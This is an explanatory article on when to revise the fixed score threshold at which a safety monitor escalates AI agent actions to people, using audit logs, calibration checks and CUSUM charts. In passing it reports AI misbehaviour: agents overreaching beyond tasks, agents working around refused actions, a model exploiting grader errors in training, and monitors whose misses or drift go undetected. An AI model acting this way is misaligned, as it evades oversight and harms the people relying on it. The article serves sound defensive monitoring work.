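# Deciding from Logged Outcomes When a Fixed AI Safety Threshold Needs Revision

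## What a fixed safety threshold does and why it goes out of date

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by acting on other software: they run commands, edit records, send messages and change settings. Most of these actions are routine, but a few could delete data or leak secrets. A company that deploys an agent can rarely afford to have a person approve every step, and it does not want every step to run unchecked either. A common compromise is a monitor, a second program that examines each action the agent proposes and gives it a score before anything happens. Actions on the safe side of a fixed number run automatically, and the rest go to a person. That number is a safety threshold. (The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are something else; they concern what a whole model can do.)

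People choose the threshold using the evidence they have at launch. It then stays fixed while the agent, its work, its reviewers and the monitor all change. The practical problem is to tell from logged actions and their outcomes when the threshold has become too loose or too strict.

### From score to action

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes one such arrangement, a small guard model of the same name trained for agents in office software. For each proposed action, the guard reads the user's task, the steps so far and any note on the user's preferences, then assigns probabilities to three verdicts: execute, ask and refuse. If "refuse" is the most probable, the action is blocked whatever the threshold. Otherwise, the software divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", and runs the action if the result reaches the threshold. Operators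 set the threshold by hand, and raising it makes the guard more cautious without retraining. The setting that best balanced needless questions against failures to ask when needed was 0.78 for a password vault, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

A value of 0.78 on this scale measures the guard's preference between two verdicts, not how often the actions that run turn out badly. To measure that, the score has to be a calibrated probability of harm, meaning that scores match the rates at which harm occurs. Of a thousand actions scored 0.02, for example, about twenty should prove harmful. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to rank harmful actions above harmless ones. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that a system can do well on one and badly on the other, and that both matter once a confidence threshold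 controls whether to act or escalate.

When a monitor scores actions for harm, "threshold" can mean two things. The risk limit is the highest probability of harm that policy allows for an action run without review. The cut-off is the score at which an action goes to a person for review instead of running automatically. The two numbers are equal when the monitor is perfectly calibrated, which is probably why people so often treat them as one.

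Some cut-offs are percentiles rather than probabilities. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's RADAR system, which lands code changes without human review if they pass several checks, including a cut-off on their risk-score percentile. The default cut-off admits the safest 5% of changes written by people and the safest 20% of those from most AI tools, rising to 50% for tools with a good record. Read literally, this kind of cut-off fixes the share of changes that pass but not their risk, so the same share would still pass if every change became twice as dangerous.

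### Where the risk limit comes from

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of having a person review it. Running the action without review costs *pL* on average; review costs *c*. So the action should run when

*pL* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/*L*.

With a review cost *c* of 2 and a loss *L* of 100, the risk limit is *c*/*L* = 0.02. The units don't matter because the limit depends only on the ratio. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the same rule to decide when to check an answer before release. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the equivalent rule that an agent should act when its probability of being right is at least 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 0.98 here.

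The formula can use real figures for lost time. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) studies failed test jobs at Mozilla, where each failure is either a real fault in new code or a passing glitch. Escalating a failure to a person takes 0.25 hours, and dismissing a real fault as a glitch loses two developer-hours. The limit for dismissal is therefore a 0.25/2 = 0.125 probability that the failure is a real fault.

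The simple rule assumes that review causes the same loss, *c*, whether or not the action is harmful. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) instead assume that rejecting a patch in code review causes a loss only if the patch was good. The limit then becomes *c*/(*L* + *c*). With *c* = 2 and *L* = 100, this is 0.0196, only slightly below the simple rule's 0.02. When *L* is ten times *c*, the limit is 0.091 instead of 0.1.

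A more serious assumption is that review always prevents the loss. If reviewers catch only a fraction *r* of harmful actions, review saves *rpL* and the break-even point rises to *c*/(*rL*). If they catch half, the limit doubles to 0.04. Raising the limit is correct as arithmetic, since there is little point in paying for review that does not work, but it is perverse as safety policy. It is usually better to repair the review.

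Past data alone can't determine the best threshold, because the choice also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model that predicts ovarian cancer. With the harm of an unnecessary intervention set at 5 and the benefit of a necessary one at 80, the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The threshold that minimised misclassification in the same patients was 31%. It caught 88% of the cancers, compared with 98% at the lower threshold, because minimising misclassification treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. Safety Sentry's balanced settings have a similar gap, because they minimise the sum of two error rates without accounting for the harm of a leaked password.

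### When the score drifts and the costs do not

Drift is a lasting change in how scores relate to outcomes. Suppose that after an update, actions scored 0.01 are harmful 2% of the time. Review still counts as a loss of 2 and harm as a loss of 100, so the risk limit is still 0.02, but the cut-off must fall to 0.01 to enforce it. Finding the new cut-off from limited data takes more care than this example shows.

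*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case under controlled conditions. A language model predicted the outcomes of a simulated robot arm pushing a cube past a protected object, and the system rejected any push whose predicted hazard probability exceeded 0.23. The researchers then trained the model further on comparisons between pairs of possible outcomes. This inflated its hazard probabilities, although the penalty for a hazard had not changed. With the same cut-off, wrongly rejected pushes rose from 1.7% of cases to about 13%. Raising the cut-off to 0.46 in one run and 0.42 in another removed the loss in utility, but finding those values required true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

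Here, drift made the system too strict. Underestimating hazards is the greater worry for safety, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether such training can also cause that error. In the model of *Act or Escalate?*, a constant bias in either direction raises expected cost. But the size of an error alone is a poor guide to the harm it does. Vatsa and Eiers prove that an error in the estimated probability raises expected cost only if a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. At Mozilla, an estimate of 0.3 leads to the same escalation as the correct estimate of 0.5.

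Changing the risk limit requires a reason other than score drift. If the agent gains write access to the payroll system and the loss from a harmful action rises from 100 to 400, the limit falls to 0.005 even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Tolerance for risk can also change. Wynants and colleagues recount that two American heart associations lowered the accepted risk threshold for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that a later guideline from another US body raised it. A drift test can't settle such a disagreement, because it compares scores with outcomes and uses neither *c* nor *L*.

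Meta's experience shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of decision. The company relaxed RADAR's cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and Adams and colleagues report that changes the system reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. That figure covers everything RADAR reviewed, most of it selected for low risk, so it does not give the incident rate for the changes that the new cut-off let in. Whether the extra risk from those changes was worth taking depends on how many incidents Meta is willing to accept.

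There is also a technical reason not to tell the monitor how bad each kind of error is. Kudum and colleagues asked four AI code reviewers for the probability that a patch would fail. They first told the reviewers that accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were equally bad, then that accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad. The patch and the evidence were identical, but the reported probabilities changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. For three of the four reviewers, the change exceeded the ordinary variation between repeated calls. Mistral's reviewer often returned the threshold in the prompt as its probability. A team that revises its risk limit and puts the new value in the monitor's prompt may therefore cause the drift it is trying to detect.

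### What changes after launch

Pan and colleagues say that reliability evidence applies to the exact configuration that produced it, and that changing the model, prompt, tools or workflow calls for retesting whatever the change affects. Five sources of change matter most for a monitored agent.

A new model version is the most obvious reason a fixed threshold goes out of date. A release "changes the agent itself", as *agent-risk* (2026) puts it, so old logs describe a system that no longer runs. Chen and colleagues kept their guard fixed and switched the agent's language model from GPT-5.5 to Claude 4.7. The share of actions that ran when the guard should have asked fell from 14.7% to 7.8%, while needless questions rose from 4.8% to 7.4%.

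New tasks can also make a fixed threshold out of date, even if no software changes. On an email service absent from its training, Safety Sentry asked before 16.5% of the actions that should have run without a question, compared with 5% on familiar services. The rate at which it failed to ask when it should have also rose, from 5% to 7.7%.

The agent may also learn during deployment. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how a coding assistant that updates its weights from user feedback could gradually stop refusing, because users who object to a refusal usually have legitimate reasons. According to the paper, this kind of learning had not reached frontier models at scale as of January 2026. However, agents already use stored memories, which can change their behaviour even when their weights are frozen.

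Reviewers can become less reliable, sometimes within an afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one plainly dangerous command, testers blocked the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue by making reviewers less reliable as escalations accumulate. Because the cut-off determines how many escalations they get, a stricter one can weaken the review it relies on. If tired or lenient reviewers also judge past actions, harm can appear to fall only because their standards have dropped.

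The last source of change is the monitor, and even an improvement counts. After outside testers attacked the classifier that screens actions in Claude Code, Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate on the attack sets fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If a monitor produces scores, an upgrade like this can slightly change what every score means, so a cut-off tuned to the old scores may not be right for the new ones.

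### An operations agent with a cut-off of 0.02

In an invented example, an operations agent maintains a company's servers and accounts and proposes 10,000 actions a day. The monitor was calibrated at launch, so the cut-off equals the risk limit of 0.02. Each day 9,500 actions score below it and run automatically, and 500 go to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions needed review. A second AI agent reviewed them and denied seven, and only three ended with a question to the user.

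Of the 9,500 actions that run, the company draws a random audit sample of 400 for careful labelling. Each sampled action later gets an outcome label, which records a judgement of whether it was harmful. An action counts as harmful if a careful reviewer would have refused it. The mean predicted probability of harm among actions that run is 0.004. If the scores are right, about 38 harmful actions run each day, at an expected loss of 3,800. Reviewing all 9,500 would cost 19,000, so the company accepts that loss.

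The average of 0.004 is far below the limit of 0.02 because the limit applies to each action, and most actions score well under it. If the true probability of harm doubled at every score, the average would rise only to 0.008, still below the limit, but actions just under the cut-off would carry a risk near 0.04, twice what the policy accepts. Monitoring therefore has to compare outcomes with the risk predicted by the scores, because checking only that the average stays below the limit would miss the change.

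That comparison is noisy. The audit sample should contain an average of 1.6 harmful actions a day with no drift and 3.2 after a doubling. Suppose the team sets an alarm to go off on any day when the sample contains three or more. This alarm limit of three is a setting of the alarm, not of the agent. If harmful actions occur independently of one another, the alarm would take less than two days on average to detect a doubling, but with no drift it would still give a false alarm about every five days. A team that gets a false alarm every week will soon stop investigating them. Raising the alarm limit to six cuts false alarms to about one every five and a half months, but it also lengthens the detection delay, the time from the start of drift to the alarm, to nine or ten days on average. During that delay, the agent carries out about 360 more harmful actions than the scores predicted.

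## Building an outcome record from action logs

To run even that simple alarm, the company must know each audited action's score, which rule allowed it and how someone later judged it. Engineers usually keep logs for debugging, and even a good debugging log may lack fields that a threshold review needs.

### What to record for each action

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws requirements from 74 earlier studies and reports 128 practitioners' ratings of those requirements. Its logging requirement covers inputs, outputs, model behaviour, errors, alerts, updates and context. A team reviewing a threshold needs several more fields.

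| Field | A question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Score, unrounded | Were actions scored near 0.02 harmful about 2% of the time? |
| Cut-off in force | Did this action run because its score was low, or because the cut-off was looser that week? |
| Agent and monitor versions | Did harm rise before or after the update? |
| Context the monitor saw | How would a new monitor have scored the same action? |
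| Decision, and who made it | Did the action run automatically, or did a person approve, edit or refuse it? |
| Audit probability | How many other actions does this one stand for? |
| Outcome label, labeller and instructions | Did harm fall, or did labelling standards? |
| Times of the action and of each label | Was last week safer, or is the labelling unfinished? |

If a log lacks the right field, a question can stay unanswerable however much data the team collects. *agent-risk* explains this for replay, a way of using old logs to judge a new gate (the rule that acts on the score). Replay recomputes what the new gate would have done at each step of a logged run, up to the first step where the old and new gates' decisions differ. It is valid only if everything else stays as it was in the log and the agent has no information about which gate is in place. That information can matter. A gate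 stopped 181 of 400 runs when the agent's prompt announced it, and 153 when the prompt did not.

Suppose a logged run has four actions scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate stops a run at the first score above 0.94. The gate would stop this run at the third action, too late to prevent harm from the second but in time to prevent harm from the fourth. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run, we can't tell whether the gate would have prevented it. In a test with 300 runs of a command-line agent, recording harm at each step made it possible to certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% under such a gate. Without the step-level records, the lowest limit the same runs could support was 15.9%, and more runs would not have settled which harms the gate would have prevented.

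It is safer to store a monitor score than to rely on recomputing it later, and a score takes up only a few bytes. The researchers recovered all 3,589 monitor scores in one log by running the monitor again, but reruns depend on details that few people think to record. In another test, the same agent model, given the same inputs and random seeds, reproduced all 99 logged runs. After a change to low-level numerical settings on the server, it reproduced only two, and a new model reproduced none.

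### The cut-off decides which outcomes anyone sees

The company can use a log from a cut-off of 0.02 to work out what a cut-off of 0.01 would have done, because the actions scored between 0.01 and 0.02 ran and had consequences. It can't do the same for a cut-off of 0.03, because actions scored between 0.02 and 0.03 went to a person, and those that the person refused have no consequences to examine. This is the selective labels problem, in which the data for evaluating a decision system come from that same system, as D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

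A log with missing outcomes can make losses look smaller than they are. In a simulation in *Hidden Tails* (2026), researchers used only cases with visible outcomes to choose a prediction rule that minimised the average loss in the worst cases. That average was 0.64 on the visible cases and 0.78 on the full set.

Harm can also stay hidden among the 9,500 actions that run each day. If an agent makes a private folder public, months may pass before anyone complains, and a company that counts only reported incidents will treat the action as harmless until then. To find such harm earlier, the company has to examine some actions that nobody has complained about. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) similarly argues that when a team uses a rule to release software changes without a live trial, it can't test the rule's error guarantee for those changes unless it tries out a random share of them.

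One possible way to get outcomes for refused actions is to replay them in an inert copy of the system. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes an audit that does this with flagged actions and checks whether they would break a policy. The whole audit costs about $0.0028 per action. Those flagged actions had already run, but the same technique could work for refused ones. It finds only the violations that its rules describe. In the running example, an action counts as harmful if a careful reviewer would have refused it, so labellers can also apply that test to a random sample of the 500 escalated actions, although they will judge the refused ones without seeing any consequences. The company needs those labels to find out whether the cut-off is too strict.

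Refusing an action rarely stops the agent, either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. In a test in *agent-risk*, the gate refused risky actions and let the agent try again. When the researchers treated every refusal as the end of the run, they predicted a harm rate of 24.5%, but the rate in live runs was 28.8%. When they instead restored the saved state at each refusal and let the agent continue, they predicted 27.9%. A log should therefore link each refused action to whatever the agent did next.

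### When acting on a score changes the outcome

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in hospitals, where a model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return within 30 days. A clinician who sees a high prediction may book a follow-up appointment. The patients who go home without one are then mostly low-risk, so the model's predictions of "no return" come true more often among them than they would across all patients, and its predictions of "return" come true less often. The record therefore no longer shows how accurate the model is on its own.

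Feng and colleagues simulated six monitoring procedures, which combined three criteria with two kinds of data. The criteria were the share of predictions that came true, the same share within chosen groups of patients, and whether predicted risks were more extreme than the true risks in any group. The data came either from ordinary care or from patients assigned to follow-up at random. For the first two criteria, they divided each outcome by the probability of the treatment the patient received, so patients treated against the usual pattern counted for more. They also ran a naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment.

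The patients' true risk changed at time step 500, in twelve versions that varied the size of the change, whom it affected and which treatment it concerned. The naive procedure was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, because apparent accuracy had already dropped when the model went into use. In some other versions it was one of the slowest. Among the procedures that accounted for treatment, those that checked for overconfident predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Random assignment sped up detection only when the change concerned follow-up patients, who were less common in ordinary care.

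The researchers concluded that checking for overconfidence with ordinary care data was a reasonable choice for this model. The check requires no randomisation and no preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatments, but it assumes that the record includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which is a good reason to log context. It can also raise an alarm about a small group for whom the model was miscalibrated from the start.

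A reviewer may edit a risky command before approving it. If the edited command does no damage, the log pairs the original command's high score with a harmless outcome. The monitor will then appear to exaggerate risk unless the decision field separates "approved" from "approved with changes".

### Making 400 audited actions stand for 9,500

Each of the 9,500 actions that run in a day has a probability of 400/9,500, or about 0.042, of entering the audit sample, so each audited action stands for 9,500/400 = 23.75 actions. If labellers find three harmful actions one day, the estimate for that day is 3 × 23.75, or about 71. In general,

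estimated harmful actions = Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the audited actions, *yᵢ* is 1 if action *i* was harmful and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is its audit probability.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the same weighting to a language model in training that sometimes exploits mistakes by its automatic grader. The paper uses it to estimate how small changes to the model would raise or lower the probability of such exploits. The estimate is unbiased if every accepted case has some chance of being audited and the auditors' labels are right. Very small audit probabilities still meet the first condition, but they make the estimate unstable because a single audited harmful case then counts as many.

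One day's estimate is very uncertain. With three harmful actions among 400, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to about 207 harmful actions. Over 30 days, the sample grows to 12,000 out of 285,000. Suppose labellers find 60 harmful actions in it, compared with the 48 that the scores predict. The estimate is 60 × 23.75 = 1,425, with a standard error of about 23.75 × √60 ≈ 184 and an interval of roughly 1,065 to 1,785. That interval includes the 1,140 that the scores predict, so even a month of labels isn't enough to distinguish a 25% rise from chance. A doubling would be clear, because 96 harmful actions in the sample would give an interval of about 1,820 to 2,740.

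The company can audit some actions with higher probability than others. It may want more labels just below the cut-off, where a small error in the score can change the decision. Suppose 500 of the actions that run score between 0.01 and 0.02, and the other 9,000 score lower. Labellers could audit 100 of the 500, each with a weight of 5, and 300 of the 9,000, each with a weight of 30. If they find one harmful action in each group, the estimate is 5 + 30 = 35 harmful actions. An analyst who had lost the audit probabilities and treated all 400 audited actions alike would give each a weight of 23.75 and estimate 47.5. The same weighting lets the company sample especially dangerous kinds of action more heavily, but it can't help with a harm so rare that it never appears in the sample.

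### Late and mistaken labels

The readmission model's outcome takes up to 30 days to arrive, and a leaked password may go unnoticed for longer. Suppose labellers identify half of the harmful actions within a week and the rest within a month. If the database marks actions "not harmful" by default, the latest week will always look about half as harmful as it was, and a real doubling of harm will look like no change. The database should leave each label blank until a labeller has judged the action. The company can then compare weeks after equal waiting times, for example by counting the harm labellers found within 14 days of each action.

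Every day of labelling delay adds a day to the detection delay and, after a doubling, another 38 harmful actions. When labellers change their minds, they should add a new label and keep the old one, so that others can later reconstruct what the team knew when it revised a cut-off.

Labellers also make mistakes, and when harm is rare, false positives do more damage to the estimate than misses. Let *p* be the true harm rate, *s* the share of harmful actions that labellers catch and *f* the share of harmless ones that they wrongly mark as harmful. The rate in the record is then

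*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.004, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.005, this comes to about 0.0082, so one false positive in every 200 harmless actions makes harm look about twice as common as it is. The team could estimate *s* and *f* by mixing cases with known answers into the labelling queue, then solve for *p*. But measuring an *f* this small takes thousands of known harmless cases. It is easier to have a second person check every action marked harmful, which in the example means about three a day.

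### Approvals are not outcome labels

A person has already ruled on each of the 500 escalated actions, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it would be a mistake to label every approved action harmless. The users who approved nearly every permission prompt rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented. In the company's test with planted dangerous commands, people blocked 13.6% overall, while its classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

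*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Users also approve actions without enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

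Agents can still overreach when users write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counted 148 actions that went beyond what the task required but still ran under participants' own rules. Participants had approved 133 of them when prompted.

Fitting a cut-off to such approvals loosens it. Suppose the company counts every approved action as harmless and sets the cut-off at the score where the apparent harm rate reaches its risk limit of 0.02. If reviewers refuse 13.6% of harmful actions and no harmless ones, the apparent rate reaches 0.02 only where the true probability of harm is 0.02/0.136, or about 0.147. The cut-off would rise from 0.02 to 0.147 even though neither the agent nor the monitor had changed. At the new cut-off, the expected loss would be 14.7 from running an action, compared with 2 from reviewing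 it. A cruder policy of skipping review whenever people nearly always approve could let about 485 of the 500 daily escalations run unreviewed.

The log should record approvals as decisions. Before using them as evidence that the approved actions were harmless, the company would have to measure how often approvals are wrong by carefully labeling a random sample of them.

### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

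An AI judge is a language model that labels logged actions as harmful or harmless. It can label many actions, but its labels are biased. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) report in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* that expert review often costs several dollars per case, while a judge costs cents. They tested a judge on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. It labeled about 65.5% of them risky, while experts labeled 52.5% risky.

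Prediction-powered inference keeps the judge's labels but uses a small human-labelled sample to measure and remove their bias:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the unaudited actions + (human rate − judge's rate) on the audited actions.

Suppose the company's judge flags 1.2% of the month's 273,000 unaudited actions. It also flags 150 of the 12,000 audited actions (1.25%), but human labellers find only 60 of those 12,000 harmful (0.5%). The judge's rate is therefore 0.75 percentage points too high in the audit sample, so the corrected rate is 1.2% − 0.75% = 0.45%, or about 1,280 of the month's 285,000 actions.

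This can be less precise than ignoring the judge. If 50 of its 150 flags are right, the margin of error is about 500 actions either way, compared with 360 for the human labels alone, because 100 false flags add noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and makes only part of the judge's adjustment:

estimate = human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on the unaudited actions − judge's rate on the audited actions).

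Setting *λ* to 0 leaves out the judge's labels, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The best value here is about a third, which gives an estimate of about 1,380, give or take 310. The 12,000 human labels are then about as precise as roughly 16,000 would be without the judge. This gain is useful but much smaller than one might expect from the number of judge labels.

The judge helps more when its labels track the human ones more closely. In simulations by Merad and colleagues, 500 human labels and 1,000 judge labels were equivalent to about 1,100 human labels when the correlation was 0.9. At 0.1, the judge added almost nothing. A poor judge widens the confidence interval but does not invalidate it. In their test on real conversations, with 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, while intervals based on the judge alone did so far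 less often.

The human sample can also concentrate on cases where the judge is unsure, as long as the log records each case's probability of being audited. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops such a method, which learns where to audit as labels come in and does not assume that the judges are unbiased or independent of one another. All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they cannot remove a mistake that the human labellers make consistently.

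*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turned the correction into a continuous monitor. The monitor estimates the average risk since monitoring began and raises an alarm when a cautious lower bound on that average exceeds the launch risk by more than a set tolerance. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions, and each time step supplied one human label and fifteen from a judge. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone, about step 500 with the judge's labels added, and about step 450 with a stronger judge, GPT-4.1.

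Merad and colleagues built such monitors into a software library called GLIDE. In GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a judge labels 100 simulated conversations a week for false statements, and people check 20 of them. In one simulation, the true rate stayed at 28%, below the permitted 30%. A team that compared each week's confidence interval with the limit would have had false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15, and the monitor raised its alarm in week 38. The true weekly rate was about 55% by then, but the monitor was tracking the average since the first week, which the early good weeks had kept down.

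## Detecting calibration drift with a cumulative sum chart

A running average over the whole record, like GLIDE's, responds slowly to new drift. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, largely avoids this. It adds up evidence that the scores have gone wrong. Evidence to the contrary lowers the sum, but never below zero, so months of good outcomes don't offset later harm. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and machine-learning researchers call the same calculation the Page-Hinkley test.

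A CUSUM looks for one particular kind of change, so the company first has to decide which failure of calibration it wants to catch.

### Calibration overall, near the cut-off and within groups

Scores are calibrated overall if their average equals the overall harm rate. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call this mean calibration, the least demanding of four levels. The most demanding level requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of inputs, which they regard as utopian.

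Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Suppose that, of the 9,500 actions that run each day, the 500 scored between 0.01 and 0.02 should include 7 harmful ones, and the other 9,000 should include 31. After an update, the first group includes 14 and the second includes 24. The total is still 38, as predicted, but the actions nearest the cut-off now have an average risk of 0.028, above the limit of 0.02. Running those 500 actions costs 1,400 a day in expected harm, while reviewing them would cost 1,000.

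*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that would detect this. Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest gap between observed and predicted harmful actions in any interval of scores, divided by the total number of actions. In the example, the interval from 0.01 to 0.02 has 7 more harmful actions than predicted, which gives 7/9,500, or about 0.0007. This figure is small because only 500 of the 9,500 actions fall in that interval. Dividing it by that share gives the average error in those scores, 0.014.

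The measure also limits the loss from using bad scores. Suppose the penalties for a needless review and a missed harm add up to 1. The researchers prove that using the scores uncorrected then adds at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error to a team's loss per action, compared with using the best correction that keeps the scores in the same order.

More familiar measures are either hard to estimate or a poor guide to decisions. Expected calibration error averages the gap between score and harm rate at each exact score. A continuous score almost never repeats, so nobody can observe the harm rate at exactly 0.0137, and the usual estimates are unstable and biased. Distance from calibration measures how far the scores are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set. It can be estimated, but Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which it is almost useless. An event happens three times in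 four, so a constant forecast of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. A second forecast gives 0.76 whenever the event will not happen and 0.74 whenever it will. It is always within 0.01 of the calibrated forecast, but a rule that predicts the event at 0.75 or above is wrong every time.

Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of cardiovascular risk that ranked two million British patients about equally well, although one was miscalibrated and overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, that model selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other selected 110.

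Scores can also be right overall and at every score level but wrong within groups of actions. The monitor might underrate the risk of changes to account permissions and overrate the risk of file edits that get the same score. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes such a check in a hospital system, where researchers compared calibration across race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because checking enough groups will turn up one that looks miscalibrated by chance.

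Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for checking calibration at every score level. For smaller samples, they consider it defensible to estimate just two numbers, which describe how the scores have shifted and stretched. The audit sample contains 1.6 harmful actions a day, so the company would need about four months to collect 200.

### How scores shift and stretch

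The odds of an event with probability *x* are *x*/(1 − *x*), so a score of 0.02 means odds of 1 to 49. The linear log-odds function converts a score *x* into a corrected probability:

*g*(*x*) = *δxᵞ* / (*δxᵞ* + (1 − *x*)*ᵞ*).

It is easier to read on the scale of log odds, where it becomes a straight line:

log odds of *g*(*x*) = ln *δ* + *γ* × (log odds of *x*).

The number *δ* shifts the log odds up or down, and *γ* stretches or compresses them. If both are 1, the scores are already right. The table gives the number of harmful actions per 1,000 at three scores under different kinds of drift.

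| Score | No drift | Shift only (*δ* = 2, *γ* = 1) | Stretch only (*δ* = 1, *γ* = 0.5) | Both (*δ* = 15.8, *γ* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 31 | 0.5 |
| 0.004 | 4 | 8 | 60 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 39 | 125 | 44 |

In a log, an upward shift raises harm by about the same factor at every low score, while a stretch changes harm by a factor that varies steadily with the score. A stretch on its own leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, but every action that runs automatically scores far below that. Setting *γ* to 0.5 therefore raises harm at all three scores in the table, about thirtyfold at 0.001 and sixfold at 0.02.

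A company that watches only the average could most easily miss the drift in the last column. Harm has halved among the safest-looking actions and more than doubled at the cut-off, so the average may hardly change.

Medical researchers report roughly the same two numbers as a calibration intercept (ln *δ*) and a calibration slope (*γ*). Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The negative intercept means that the model overestimated risk, and the slope below 1 means that its predictions were too extreme.

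The two parameters *δ* and *γ* can't describe every kind of drift. If an update miscalibrates only the scores between 0.012 and 0.015, the best-fitting *δ* and *γ* may both stay close to 1. Rossellini and colleagues also construct a case in which Platt scaling, a common two-parameter correction, leaves a Cutoff Calibration Error that no amount of data removes.

### Building the chart

Suppose the company wants to know quickly if the odds of harm have doubled at every score, which means *δ* = 2 and *γ* = 1. An action scored *p* would then have a true probability of harm of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Each outcome label is evidence for or against this. The weight of the evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the outcome is with drift than without it:

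- ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*) if the action was harmful
- −ln(1 + *p*) if it was harmless.

At a score of 0.004, a harmful action adds 0.689 and a harmless one subtracts 0.004, so one harmful action outweighs about 170 harmless ones. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, gives the general formula for odds that change by a factor *Q*:

*W* = *y* ln *Q* − ln(1 − *p* + *Qp*),

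where *y* is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for a harmless one. Adding this up over 400 audited actions with an average score of 0.004 gives, for a day with *k* harmful actions,

*W* = 0.693*k* − 1.597.

Three or more harmful actions therefore count as evidence of drift, and two or fewer count against it. The chart starts at zero and keeps a running total *S* that can't go negative:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *W*).

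The floor at zero lets the chart detect drift sooner. While the scores are right, *W* averages about −0.49 a day, so after 100 days a running total without the floor would be near −49. If the odds then doubled, *W* would average +0.61 a day, and the total would take about 80 days to get back to zero.

Here is the chart for eight days in which labellers find 28 harmful actions, compared with about 13 predicted. The last column is for a different chart, described below.

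| Day | Harmful among 400 | *W* | *S* | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.21 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.87 | 3.32 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.90 | 2.41 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.56 | 4.98 | 3.19 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.48 | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.18 | 6.63 | 3.32 |

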